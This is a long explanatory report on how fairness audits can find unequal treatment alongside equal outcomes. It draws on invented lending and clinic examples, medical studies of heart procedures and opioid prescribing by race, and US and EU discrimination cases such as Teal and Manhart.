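# Unequal treatment with equal outcomes: how fairness audits test decisions and benefits together

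## Treatment, outcome and benefit: the quantities an audit compares

A fairness audit checks whether a lender, hospital, employer or automated system treats groups of people differently, and whether it has good reason to. The groups are usually ones that discrimination law protects, such as women and men or people of different races. An auditor can compare the decisions themselves, for example how much credit or care each group gets, and can also compare how many people in each group later repay or recover, but the two comparisons may give different results.

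Suppose a lender made loans to 1,000 people in each of two groups last year. The loans averaged $10,000 in group 1 and $7,000 in group 2, and 920 borrowers in each group repaid. An auditor who compared only repayment would find no difference and end the audit. Comparing only loan sizes would reveal a $3,000 difference in the averages, but not whether it hurt group 2, kept its members out of debts they could not afford, or had no effect on them.

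### The quantities and how they connect

G is the group a person belongs to. X stands for the covariates, the facts about a person that the decision-maker observes but does not set, such as income and credit history. T is the treatment decision, which covers anything the decision-maker controls and gives to the person, including approval and the loan's size, length and interest rate. Y is the outcome, or what happens to the person afterwards; here it is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not. A treatment gap is a difference in T between groups, and an outcome gap is a difference in Y between groups. The invented lender has a treatment gap of $3,000 and an outcome gap of zero.

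A simple causal diagram links the four:

G → X → T → Y

Group membership affects income, income affects the loan, and the loan affects repayment. Three direct arrows complete the picture. G → T is there because the lender may react to the group itself, and X → Y because income helps people repay whatever the loan. G → Y covers cases, mostly medical, where group membership bears on the outcome by some other route. The diagram follows Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, who write S and Z where G and T stand here. Their complaint about earlier work is that many studies file loan amount and interest rate under X, as if the applicant had walked in with them. The bank sets those terms. Filing them with the applicant's own features hides the decisions that an audit ought to look at. The same sorting works in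 other fields, and these examples come from their paper:

| Field | Covariates (X) | Treatment decision (T) | Outcome (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | salary, savings, employment history | approval, amount, duration, interest rate | repayment |
| Bail | criminal history, type of crime | release, bail amount, conditions | re-offence |
| Health | medical history, lab results | hospitalization, medication, surgery | re-hospitalization |
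| Hiring | education, experience | job offer, hours, salary | job performance |

Suppose group 2 has lower incomes on average. When the auditor compares people with the same income and credit history, the difference in loan size falls from $3,000 to $1,000. The $1,000 is the direct treatment gap, which corresponds to the arrow G → T. The $3,000 is the total treatment gap, which also includes the effect of group membership through covariates. Because no arrow points into G, the total gap equals the raw difference between the two groups' average loan sizes. The estimate of the direct gap depends on which covariates the auditor includes. If the lender also considered job tenure and the auditor did not, some of the $1,000 may be due to differences in job tenure.

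The remaining quantity is the benefit, B: the difference a treatment makes to a person's outcome, compared with not receiving it or receiving another. Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, work with the same quantity for homeless services, as a person's outcome with housing minus the same person's outcome without it. For a borrower in group 2 it is

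B = Y($7,000) − Y($10,000)

that is, whether the person repays the smaller loan minus whether the same person would have repaid the larger one. B is 1 for someone whom only the smaller loan keeps solvent, and 0 for someone who would repay both or neither. It is −1 for someone who needed the full $10,000 to buy the van that earns the repayments.

One of the two terms is always a counterfactual, because each borrower got only one loan. If 92% of group 2 would have repaid $10,000 as well, the average benefit of the smaller loans is zero. If only 84% would have, the smaller loans raised repayment by 8 percentage points, but the lender's records would be the same.

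### The legal categories and their technical namesakes

US discrimination law recognises two kinds of complaint. Disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the employment statute that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces, forbids discrimination in hiring, pay and conditions "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Disparate impact means a neutral practice burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. Under Title VII, the complaining party must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can respond that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The complaining party can still win by identifying an alternative practice that the employer refuses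 to adopt. Business necessity is not a defence to a disparate treatment claim.

Federal enforcement of the second category, disparate impact, is weakening. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau concluded in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the federal statute on credit discrimination does not authorize disparate-impact claims. The rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The Justice Department has also called the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines for employment unconstitutional, but its opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

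Machine learning researchers turned both categories into conditions that a program can check. Under these conditions, a model avoids disparate treatment if it does not take the group attribute as an input, and avoids disparate impact if each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. Neither condition includes intent or justification, which the legal categories depend on. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, therefore called the technical versions "treatment disparity" and "impact disparity". The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* avoids the legal phrases in its discussion because they have precise legal meanings.

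Lipton and colleagues insisted on the difference because some algorithms try to satisfy both technical rules at once. These algorithms use the group attribute during training to push decision rates together, then drop it when making decisions. The researchers tested one on synthetic hiring data in which past hiring depended only on work experience. On average, the women have about 5 years of experience and the men 11, and the women have longer hair. An ordinary model hires women at 26% of the men's rate, with 96% accuracy. The algorithm raises the ratio to 105%, but accuracy drops to 74%. It does this by favoring applicants with long hair, using hair length as a rough proxy for sex. As a result, some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience lose jobs they would have had, and some long-haired men with less experience gain jobs.

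The paper also proves that openly setting a separate cutoff for each group gives the most accurate decisions for any required level of parity in decision rates. But Title VII expressly forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests.

### Where the vocabulary misleads

The word "outcome" causes the most confusion. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, describes a classifier as a mapping from people to outcomes, so university admission is itself an outcome. Lipton and colleagues define impact disparity as a difference in outcomes, but they measure it by comparing the share of each group that gets a favourable decision, a difference this report calls a treatment gap. Majumdar and colleagues try to separate decisions from outcomes, yet they list claim approval as the outcome in insurance, although the insurer also decides that. An auditor who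 reports "equal outcomes" may have counted either approvals or repayments, so readers need to check which.

A treatment gap does not by itself prove disparate treatment, because the whole gap may arise through covariates. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) gives an example in which gender affects researchers' productivity, productivity affects who gets a faculty position, and gender has no direct effect on the appointment. Women hold fewer positions in this example, but the paper locates the bias in productivity rather than in the appointment.

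*What's in a Name?* (2024), a study of race and gender bias in language models, acknowledges that an audit that varies only a name measures the effect of the name. Because names correlate strongly with race and gender, a gap between names may amount to disparate impact, but the audit does not test for disparate treatment.

Disparate treatment can also occur when the direct gap is zero. Deliberate discrimination through a proxy counts as disparate treatment, and Lipton and colleagues give the example of literacy tests for voters. An auditor who included the test score among the covariates and held it fixed would find no direct gap. Majumdar and colleagues liken the direct gap to disparate treatment, which is a reasonable first approximation, but the gap alone cannot establish whether disparate treatment occurred in the legal sense.

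### The standard criteria

Four criteria recur in the technical literature, and all of them look at T in one way or another.

Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. This requirement depends only on T. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other.

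Hardt and colleagues instead propose equalized odds, which requires equal approval rates across groups among people who repay, and also among people who default. An audit using it compares T across groups among people with the same Y.

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar decisions. It compares T between people with similar X, so someone must supply a defensible measure of similarity.

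*A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (Hertweck and Heitz, 2021) describes a decision as counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. The criterion covers every path from G to T, so a gap that arises through income violates it just as a direct one does.

None of these criteria uses B. Equalized odds comes closest because it uses Y, but it treats repayment as a fixed fact about the applicant, and loan terms can change whether someone repays. The same person may repay a $7,000 loan but default on a $10,000 one, so it is unclear whether to compare them with people who repay or people who default. A later criterion, benefit fairness, requires that people with the same expected benefit B receive the treatment at the same rate, whatever their group.

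The repayment check that the invented lender passed is one half of a criterion called sufficiency, which compares actual results among people who received the same decision. Hertweck and Heitz note that equal repayment among accepted women and men might be taken as proof of an unbiased decision. The lender would pass checks on approvals and repayment while paying out $3,000 less to each borrower in group 2, because these checks treat every approved loan as the same decision, whatever its size.

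### Four combinations

An audit can find a treatment gap, an outcome gap, both or neither. A gap counts as absent if it is within the tolerance, the largest gap that the auditor agreed in advance to consider negligible.

| | No outcome gap | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|
| **No treatment gap** | Same loans, same repayment | Same loans, different repayment |
| **Treatment gap** | **Smaller loans, same repayment (the case at issue)** | Smaller loans, different repayment |

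Homeless services in Los Angeles are an example of equal treatment with unequal outcomes. Jo and colleagues cite a 2018 report by a committee of the city's homeless services authority. The services seemed to match Black and white people to housing at the same rate, but Black people returned to homelessness at a higher rate than any other group.

Jo and colleagues show that it takes something close to a coincidence for a system to reach the top-left cell, where treatment and outcomes are both equal. A group's success rate is the rate it would have without help, plus the share of its members who get help times their average benefit. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 would stay housed unaided, and half of each group gets a unit. For the groups to end with equal success rates, the average benefit in group 2 has to be 40 percentage points higher than in group 1, since half of 40 is the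 initial 20-point gap. This calculation uses group averages, so it assumes that the agency does not favour the people within each group who would gain most. Nothing guarantees a difference of that size, and the group that starts ahead may also gain more from housing.

In the bottom-right cell, both kinds of audit find a difference between the groups, but its cause is disputed. The smaller loans may have caused the difference in repayment, or the lender may have made them smaller because it foresaw that difference. The invented lender belongs in the bottom-left cell. Group 2 gets smaller loans but repayment is the same in both groups, so an auditor who checks only outcomes has no reason to look further.

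## How a group can be treated worse and still do as well

The sum that explained the housing example works for any treatment:

success rate = baseline + share treated × average effect on the treated

The baseline is the group's success rate without treatment, and the effect is the average benefit, in percentage points, among the members who got the treatment. The identity is exact however the decision-maker chooses people, provided that treating one person does not change what happens to another. (It would fail for a vaccine, which also protects the neighbours.)

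A hypothetical clinic treats 60% of the patients in group A and 30% of those in group B, and 70% of each group recovers. The clinic knows these rates but not either group's baseline recovery rate or treatment effect, because nobody can observe how treated patients would have fared untreated. Each group therefore has one equation with two unknowns. In group B, for example, the baseline is 70 − 0.3 × 20 = 64% if the effect is 20 points, and 70% if the effect is zero.

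An auditor wants to know how group B would do if the clinic treated 60% of its members too. Treating another 30% of the group would change its recovery rate by 0.3 times the average effect of treatment on those extra patients.

### Five explanations for the same records

All five rows below fit the clinic's records. Baselines and recovery rates are percentages, and effects are in percentage points.

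| Explanation | Baseline (A, B) | Effect on the treated (A, B) | Effect on the next 30% of group B | Group B's recovery at group A's treatment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment does nothing | 70, 70 | 0, 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Group B starts ahead | 58, 64 | 20, 20 | 20 | 76 |
| Group B responds more | 64, 64 | 10, 20 | 20 | 76 |
| The treatment harms | 76, 73 | −10, −10 | −10 | 67 |
| The treatment goes exactly to those who gain | 58, 64 | 20, 20 | 0 | 70 |

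If the treatment has no benefit, group B is no worse off for receiving it less often. Its members may even be better off, since more of group A's patients bear its cost and side effects.

Group B may instead have a head start, perhaps because its patients are younger or have milder disease. The treatment then raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points for anyone who gets it, and group A matches group B's recovery rate only because its patients are treated at twice the rate. Even though the recovery rates are equal, for every 1,000 patients in group B, the clinic leaves 60 ill whom it could have cured.

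A stronger response in group B produces the same loss, but it can also be a sign of a double standard. Chandra and Staiger (2010), in *Identifying Provider Prejudice in Healthcare*, imagine doctors who treat most patients if treatment adds three months of life, but minority patients only if it adds five. The minority patients they treat therefore gain more on average than the other patients they treat. If the clinic works this way, it has already treated the members of group B with the most to gain, so the next 30% would gain less than 20 points each, and 76% is an upper limit.

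If the treatment is harmful, the clinic has served group A badly, rather than group B, by treating group A more often. Raising group B's treatment rate to group A's would cut group B's recovery rate from 70% to 67%. Lowering group A's treatment rate to group B's would raise group A's recovery rate from 70% to 73%.

The last possibility is that the clinic treats exactly the patients who benefit. Suppose the treatment adds 20 points for some patients and nothing for the rest, and those who benefit make up 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Treating more of group B would then help no one.

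The head-start row and the well-targeted row have the same baselines, shares treated and effects on the treated, but an auditor should reach opposite verdicts on them. Splitting the records by treatment may not distinguish them either, because the recovery rates could be the same in both cases, at 84% for group B's treated patients and 64% for its untreated patients. The rows differ only in what the treatment would have done for the untreated members of group B. Even a precise measurement of the effect on treated patients therefore can't settle the verdict. A lending audit similarly depends on how applicants would have repaid loans they never got.

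### When the equality comes from the measurement

Equal outcomes can also be an artefact. Suppose half of each group has severe disease and the other half has mild disease. The treatment adds 20 points to recovery in severe cases and subtracts 20 in mild ones, where its side effects outweigh its benefits. The clinic treats 60% of group A and 30% of group B, regardless of severity.

| | Baseline | Group A's recovery | Group B's recovery |
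|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| Mild cases | 80 | 68 | 74 |
| All patients | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The average effect is zero, so an auditor who looked only at whole groups would conclude that the treatment does nothing. But group B's severe patients do six points worse than group A's, while its mild patients do six points better. The clinic could also raise group B's recovery rate to 76% without giving more treatments. It would treat 60% of the group's severe cases and none of the mild ones, which is still 30% of the group.

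The same treatment can help some people in a population and harm others. Chandra and Staiger studied reperfusion, the emergency reopening of a blocked heart artery, usually with clot-dissolving drugs. The patients whom doctors were most likely to treat gained the most from it. Among patients whom doctors were very unlikely to treat, the few who received it appeared to do worse than they would have without it.

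The result also depends on when outcomes are measured. In the same data, women who got reperfusion were more likely to die in the first three days, possibly from strokes, a known side effect. By day 30, the treatment had raised women's survival by about two percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the first three days would have concluded that women were better off without it.

The outcome measured can also be too narrow. Heart surgery relieves chest pain and delays death, so two groups with the same survival rate may live with very different amounts of pain.

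### Heart procedures in veterans' hospitals

The US Veterans Health Administration is a good place to look for a treatment gap that money does not explain. Oddone, Petersen and Weinberger (2001) point out in *Health-Care Use in the Veterans Health Administration* that most of its patients pay nothing and its doctors earn salaries, so neither group has a financial reason to choose or avoid a procedure.

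In *Racial Variation in Cardiac Procedure Use and Survival Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, Peterson, Thibault and colleagues (1994) studied the discharge records of 33,641 male veterans who had heart attacks between 1988 and 1990, drawn from all 158 acute care hospitals in the veterans' health system. They counted three procedures in the 90 days after admission: catheterization, which lets doctors examine the heart's arteries through a thin tube; angioplasty, which widens a blocked artery with a balloon; and bypass surgery. After adjusting for patient and hospital characteristics, they found that Black patients were 33% less likely than white patients to have catheterization, 42% less likely to have angioplasty and 54% less likely to have bypass surgery. Yet Black patients were more likely to survive 30 days, and the two groups' survival did not differ significantly at one or two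 years.

Each of the five explanations could produce this result. The extra procedures for white patients may have been useless or, in the short run, harmful. Doctors may have picked the right patients in both groups, or Black patients may have lost years of life and a better baseline hid the loss. The discharge files could not show which explanation was right because they held no clinical data. Without such data, Oddone and colleagues note, nobody can tell whether Black patients got too few procedures or white patients too many.

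Some later evidence supports the head start. In *Racial differences in mortality among men hospitalized*, Jha, Shlipak and colleagues (2001) compared deaths among Black and white men in the veterans' system. California Healthline's *Black Men Have Lower Mortality than Whites in Veterans Hospitals* reported that, among men admitted with common illnesses, including heart failure, lung disease and diabetes, Black patients' risk of death in the first 30 days was 25% lower than white patients'. Jha called the difference a mystery. Fewer heart procedures cannot explain an advantage this broad, because angioplasty does not treat lung disease.

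The advantage may come from which patients are admitted to hospital. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Mortality Across the Veterans Health Administration* reports that, among everyone who used the veterans' system, not only inpatients, Black veterans had death rates 6% higher than white veterans of the same age and sex. The difference disappeared after adjustment for existing illnesses. Black veterans in general therefore did not have a lower risk of death to begin with, though those admitted to hospital may have.

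*Impact of race on cardiac care and outcomes in veterans* (2002) added the missing clinical detail for 606 Black and 4,005 white heart attack patients at 81 hospitals. Within 90 days, 6.9% of Black patients and 12.5% of white patients had bypass surgery. Neither patients' refusals nor differences in their arteries explained the gap. 32.4% of Black patients and 48.2% of white patients received clot-dissolving drugs. The study found no difference in death rates between the two groups at 30 days, one year or three years.

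The identity shows that the equal death rates can prove little here. Suppose bypass surgery raised three-year survival by 20 points for everyone who had it, which is generous. The 5.6-point gap in surgery would then lower Black patients' survival by 0.056 × 20, or about 1.1 points. For the clot-dissolving drugs, Chandra and Staiger cite nine trials in which early treatment cut deaths within 35 days by 1.9 percentage points. At that rate, the 15.8-point gap in drug treatment would lower survival by 0.3 points, or three more deaths per 1,000 Black patients. A study with 606 Black patients cannot reliably detect losses of either size, so its result is compatible with both a harmless gap and one that causes deaths.

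An auditor learns more from evidence on who would benefit. In *Racial variation in the use of coronary-revascularization procedures*, Peterson, Shaw and colleagues (1997) followed 12,402 patients with coronary disease at Duke University, about a tenth of them Black, after catheterization. They estimated how much a procedure to restore blood flow would improve each patient's survival. Among those with the most to gain, 42% of Black patients and 61% of white patients had bypass surgery. That gap is hard to explain if doctors were simply sparing Black patients unnecessary operations. Black patients also had lower survival over five years, and the researchers concluded that doctors were underusing the procedures in Black patients. The survival difference alone would not prove this, since other differences between the groups could have caused it, but together with the gap in surgery among patients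 with the most to gain, it makes a strong case.

Chandra and Staiger reached a different conclusion about reperfusion, using clinical charts from a national project covering more than 200,000 heart attack patients in 1994 and 1995. Black patients were 6.1 percentage points less likely than white patients to get reperfusion, though survival was similar. Among patients with the same estimated chance of treatment, Black patients benefited no more from it than white patients, and perhaps slightly less. If Black patients had been held to a higher standard for treatment, those who were treated would have benefited more than comparable white patients.

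This fits the explanation that treatment was well targeted better than it fits the others, if the charts recorded most of what doctors knew about their patients. The estimates passed one check on that assumption, because they implied a survival gain of 1.9 points for men and women together, the same as in the trials.

The two verdicts can both be right because bypass surgery and clot-dissolving drugs are different treatments. The drugs work less well the later they are given, and 43% of Black patients reached hospital within six hours of the start of chest pain, compared with 54% of white patients. Chandra and Staiger mention ambulance delays as one possible reason for the gap. If so, the hospital's choices may have been sound, but only because Black patients had already been treated worse on the way there.

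*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Management and Outcomes* shows the same pattern in recent national data on heart attacks complicated by dangerous heart rhythms. Black patients had lower odds than white patients of receiving bypass surgery or an implanted defibrillator, but similar adjusted odds of dying in hospital. Death in hospital is an especially poor measure of a defibrillator's benefit, because the device mostly prevents deaths after discharge.

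### Opioid prescriptions and overdose deaths

US doctors have long prescribed fewer opioid painkillers to Black patients than to white patients. For more than a decade, Black patients also died from overdoses at a lower rate, and overdose death was the outcome that drew the most attention.

Ly (2021), in *Association of Patient Race and Ethnicity With Differences in Opioid Prescribing*, measured the treatment gap in insurance claims for 274,771 Medicare patients aged 66 or older with new low back pain between 2007 and 2014. Ly compared patients of the same doctor, so the gap could not come from white patients seeing doctors who prescribed more freely. On average, a doctor prescribed opioids to 11.5% of white patients and 9.9% of Black patients. Among patients who came back five or more times, the clearest sign of lasting pain, the gap was about five percentage points.

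*Trends in Black and White Opioid Mortality in the United States, 1979–2015* (Alexander, Kiang and Barbieri, 2018) measured opioid deaths using US death certificates. Until 1993 the opioid death rate among white people was about 0.7 times the rate among Black people. Prescription opioids then drove the white rate up, while the Black rate stayed flat from 1994 to 2011. By 2010 the white rate was more than twice the Black rate.

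In terms of deaths, the case resembles the harmful treatment in the table. For *How Racial Bias May Have Saved 14,000 Black Lives* (Frakt and Monkovic, 2019), Kiang calculated that 14,124 more Black Americans would have died between 1999 and 2017 if their death rate from prescription opioids had matched that of white Americans. The calculation assumed that the public health response would have stayed the same, and it ignored any resulting change in deaths from heroin and fentanyl.

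Kiang replaced the Black death rate with the white death rate, rather than estimating how many Black people would have died at white *prescribing* rates. In the harmful-treatment row, group A's recovery rate is 70%, but group B's would fall to 67% at group A's treatment rate because its baseline is lower. The two calculations agree only if the groups have the same baseline and respond to the treatment in the same way, and there is reason to doubt that they do here. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* accepts that lower prescribing may explain part of the difference in overdoses. But it also cites evidence that young Black people in the 1990s avoided opioids after seeing what crack and heavy policing had done to older people around them. If so, their baseline risk of overdose was lower, and some of the 14,124 would have lived whatever their doctors prescribed.

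Nor did doctors withhold the drugs because they foresaw the danger. Frakt and Monkovic cite researchers who attribute the lower prescribing partly to false beliefs that Black patients feel less pain or are more likely to become addicted. In UCLA Health's *Do doctors treat pain differently based on their patients' race?*, Ly said that the later harm to white patients "doesn't absolve physicians of this differential treatment".

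Counting deaths also leaves out pain relief, the purpose of the drugs. Frakt and Monkovic note that Black patients were more likely to endure needless pain from illnesses such as cancer. Opioids worked for those patients, but doctors withheld them. Other treatments only partly made up for this. Ly found that Black patients were prescribed anti-inflammatory drugs slightly more often (25.0% against 23.8%), but Aronowitz, a researcher interviewed by NPR Illinois (2020), pointed to evidence that Black Americans have less access to physical therapy and acupuncture. Aronowitz rejects the idea that racism in health care has any upside.

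Ly's claims data contain no measure of pain. Ly tracked long-term opioid use in the following year, which was 1.8% among white patients and 1.4% among Black patients. But Ly counted patients as long-term users if doctors prescribed them at least 180 days' supply, so this measure partly reflects another treatment decision. If doctors prescribe less to Black patients, the figure for Black patients would be lower even if the two groups were equally prone to dependence.

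The advantage in overdose deaths did not last. According to *Vital Signs*, the overdose death rate per 100,000 people in 25 states and the District of Columbia rose from 27.0 in 2019 to 38.9 in 2020 for Black people, and from 25.2 to 30.7 for white people. Garnett and Miniño (2026), in *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024*, give national rates of 48.9 for Black people and 33.1 for white people in 2023, and 33.8 and 24.7 in 2024. These figures cover all drugs, but the main one is fentanyl, which people mostly buy outside the health system, so a doctor's reluctance to prescribe offers little protection against it. *Racial Disparities in Unmet Pain Treatment Preference, Pain Treatment Satisfaction* similarly criticizes the claim that low prescribing protected Black patients for relying on prescription data and overlooking opioids that people get elsewhere.

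Audits in 2010 and 2020 would therefore have ranked the two groups in opposite orders, though none of this proves that undertreated pain caused the later deaths.

Cutting opioid prescriptions for everyone may not reduce overdose deaths, even if prescribing caused harm. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program* examined state laws that make doctors check a patient's past prescriptions before writing a new one. Between 2013 and 2020, these laws had no overall effect on deaths from the main prescription opioids, and total overdose deaths rose in counties under them. The researchers suggest that some people who already depended on prescriptions turned to heroin or fentanyl. Taking opioids away from a dependent patient has different effects from never prescribing them, so an auditor cannot infer the effects of taking them away from the low Black death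 rates of the 2000s.

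## Whether equal outcomes excuse unequal treatment in law

A decision-maker who has treated one group worse may argue in defense that the group did just as well in the end. US courts have heard versions of this defense for decades, mostly in employment cases, and have usually rejected it. How much it helps depends on whether the complaint alleges disparate treatment or disparate impact.

The invented lender could face both complaints. Income and credit history account for $2,000 of its gap. A complaint about that part would allege disparate impact, and the lender could defend those criteria by showing that it needs them. If the lender cut loans by the remaining $1,000 because of the borrowers' group, it committed disparate treatment, and equal repayment would not excuse it.

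### What each side has to prove

Disparate impact goes back to Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had confined its Black employees to the labour department. In 1965 it began to require a high school diploma or passing marks on two aptitude tests from anyone who wanted to transfer out. Bains, a civil rights lawyer who served in the Biden White House, notes in a January 2026 paper for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights that the company introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. Nobody proved that the company meant to exclude Black workers, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it because the requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection to job performance.

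Later cases built on Griggs to set out the steps of a disparate-impact claim, and Congress wrote those steps into Title VII in 1991. Bains explains that the worker's statistics must compare the people selected with the qualified people available for the job, rather than with the general population. Courts typically look for a disparity that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies have also treated a group's selection rate as suspect if it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate.

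An employer can defend a practice as a business necessity by showing that it is related to job performance, for example by checking test scores against later work. The employer does not have to show that it would fail without the practice. Even if the employer proves the practice is job-related, the worker can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative.

So an employer can use outcomes to support this defence by showing that people with higher test scores do better work. Showing only that its Black and white employees perform equally well is not enough, because that comparison leaves out everyone the test excluded.

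Employers have much less scope to justify disparate treatment. Title VII allows them to hire by sex, religion or national origin where the characteristic is a genuine requirement of the job, but never by race. Otherwise, an employer's main defence is that it acted for some other reason. Proof that the treatment did the group no harm on average does not rebut the complaint.

### A failed test and a balanced promotion list

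The fullest discussion of balanced results as a defence is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut et al. v. Teal et al* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other Black employees had worked for almost two years as provisional supervisors in a Connecticut welfare agency. They had to pass a written test to keep their posts, and all four failed. The state had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the test's effect on Black candidates, but their pass rate was still 68% of the white candidates' rate.

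The four sued, and about a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 people from the list of those who had passed. It chose them based on past work, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Won promotion | 11 (22.9%) | 35 (13.5%) |
| Promotions as a share of those who passed | 42.3% | 17.0% |

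Among those who passed, Black candidates were about two and a half times as likely as white candidates to be promoted, which more than offset their lower pass rate. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, by five votes to four. Justice Brennan's majority opinion relied on a clause of Title VII that forbids employers to classify employees in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities. The test had shut out 22 Black candidates. About 12 of them would have passed at the white pass rate, and promoting 11 other people did not help those 12. The state could still win if it showed that the test measured skills a supervisor needs. Brennan also accepted that a balanced workforce can be evidence in disputes over whether an employer meant to discriminate.

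Justice Powell wrote the dissent, and Chief Justice Burger, who had written Griggs, joined it. Powell argued that disparate impact is by definition a claim about groups. The four employees had based their case on group pass rates, then objected when the state replied with group promotion rates. Powell also predicted that employers would drop their tests or hire by quota. Some might make the test score part of one overall decision, leaving no separate step to challenge, and then promote fewer Black candidates than Connecticut had.

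The logical complaint has some force. The majority's answer depends heavily on the wording of one clause, and Brennan conceded that the neighbouring clause, on hiring and pay, might have supported the state if it had stood alone. Powell's warning about single decisions also applies to software. If a model turns a whole application into one score, an auditor has no intermediate pass rate to examine. But many hiring systems work in stages, and a program that rejects people at the first stage is in the same position as Connecticut's test.

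The state controlled both who passed the test and who was promoted, so both were treatment decisions. The Court did not consider how well anyone performed as a supervisor. Teal therefore stops an employer from using one treatment decision to offset another, but it does not directly address cases where a group gets worse terms and ends up no worse off.

### A pension that cost women more

The U.S. Supreme Court had come closer to that problem four years earlier, in Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart (1978). The department gave men and women with the same salary and service the same monthly pension, but required women to contribute 14.84% more. Its reason was that women live longer on average and so collect more monthly payments. One woman's contributions came to $18,171.40, against $12,843.53 for a comparable man. (The first figure includes interest; the opinion does not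 say whether the second does.)

Nobody disputed the difference in life expectancy. The department argued that the more valuable pension made up for the lower take-home pay, so women as a class lost nothing. The Court accepted that this argument might defeat a claim based on the effect on women as a class, but not a claim that the department had charged each woman more because of her sex. The many women who die earlier than the average man would have taken home smaller paychecks throughout their careers and received nothing extra in return.

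Justice Stevens's majority opinion tested the department's argument by applying it to race. In 1973 a white baby could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9, yet Title VII plainly would not allow different pension contributions by race. Stevens also observed that group insurance always makes some people subsidize others. For example, unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones, and few people call that unfair. The department had also been inconsistent, because it charged men and women equally for death benefits, which are worth less to people who live longer.

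The department argued, in effect, that women should pay more because their pensions cost more. The law on price discrimination between businesses allows a seller to justify different prices by different costs, but the U.S. Supreme Court found no such defence in Title VII.

Chief Justice Burger, dissenting on this point, replied that an employer can measure a job applicant's strength but cannot know when an employee will die. He argued that when nobody can judge the individual in advance, reliable group statistics are the closest available substitute. His argument supports using statistics better than it supports using sex alone. The department had considered no other factor, although smoking, for instance, may explain a good part of the difference in life expectancy.

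The ruling favours equal treatment even when it makes average results less equal. Under the old plan, women paid more and got back about as much per dollar as men did. Under a plan with equal contributions and equal monthly pensions, women on average get back more. The Court said that a challenge by men to that difference would fail, because what each retiree collects depends on how long that person actually lives. But it denied the women a refund, partly because pension managers could reasonably have thought the old plan was lawful.

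Manhart allowed employers to set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy a pension on the open market, where insurers used separate mortality tables for each sex. Arizona v. Norris, the follow-up case whose opinions Education Week (1983) printed, narrowed this option by ruling that an employer may not offer women smaller monthly pensions than men for the same contributions, even through outside insurers.

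### How much harm is enough

In Heckler v. Mathews (1984), the plaintiff could not have gained any money by winning. Congress had decided in 1977 to deduct people's government pensions from the Social Security benefits they received as spouses. For five years it exempted those who would have qualified for benefits under the old rules, which required husbands, but not wives, to show that they had depended on their spouse financially. Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, could not show this, so he faced a deduction that a woman in his position would have escaped. But Congress had also provided that if a court struck down the exemption, everyone would face the deduction, so some women would have lost benefits if Mathews had won.

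The U.S. Supreme Court held that Mathews could still sue. It reasoned that unequal treatment can itself cause "serious noneconomic injuries" by marking members of a group as inferior, whether or not they have a right to the money. But Mathews lost the case. According to the Social Security Administration's account, the justices unanimously upheld the exemption as justified because it protected people who had planned their retirement around the old rules.

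Muldrow v. City of St. Louis (2024) settled how much harm an employee must show to challenge a transfer as discriminatory. Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant, worked in the department's intelligence division until a new commander moved her and gave the post to a man. Her rank and pay stayed the same, but she lost a take-home car, her status on an FBI task force and a regular weekday schedule. The lower courts rejected her claim because they found that the move had not left her significantly worse off.

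All nine justices agreed that the lower courts were wrong. Justice Kagan's majority opinion requires some harm to a term or condition of the job, but it need not be significant. Justice Kavanaugh would have gone further and treated a transfer made because of someone's sex as harmful in itself. An auditor who compared only rank and pay in St. Louis would have missed what Muldrow complained about.

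### European law

European Union law also has two categories, direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, and the victim does not have to prove intent. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A decision-maker can justify such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination is generally lawful only under an exception written into the legislation, although the rules on age are looser.

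The European counterpart to Manhart is Test-Achats (2011). A 2004 directive barred insurers from varying premiums and benefits by sex, but let member states opt out where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court of Justice struck down the opt-out, effective December 21, 2012.

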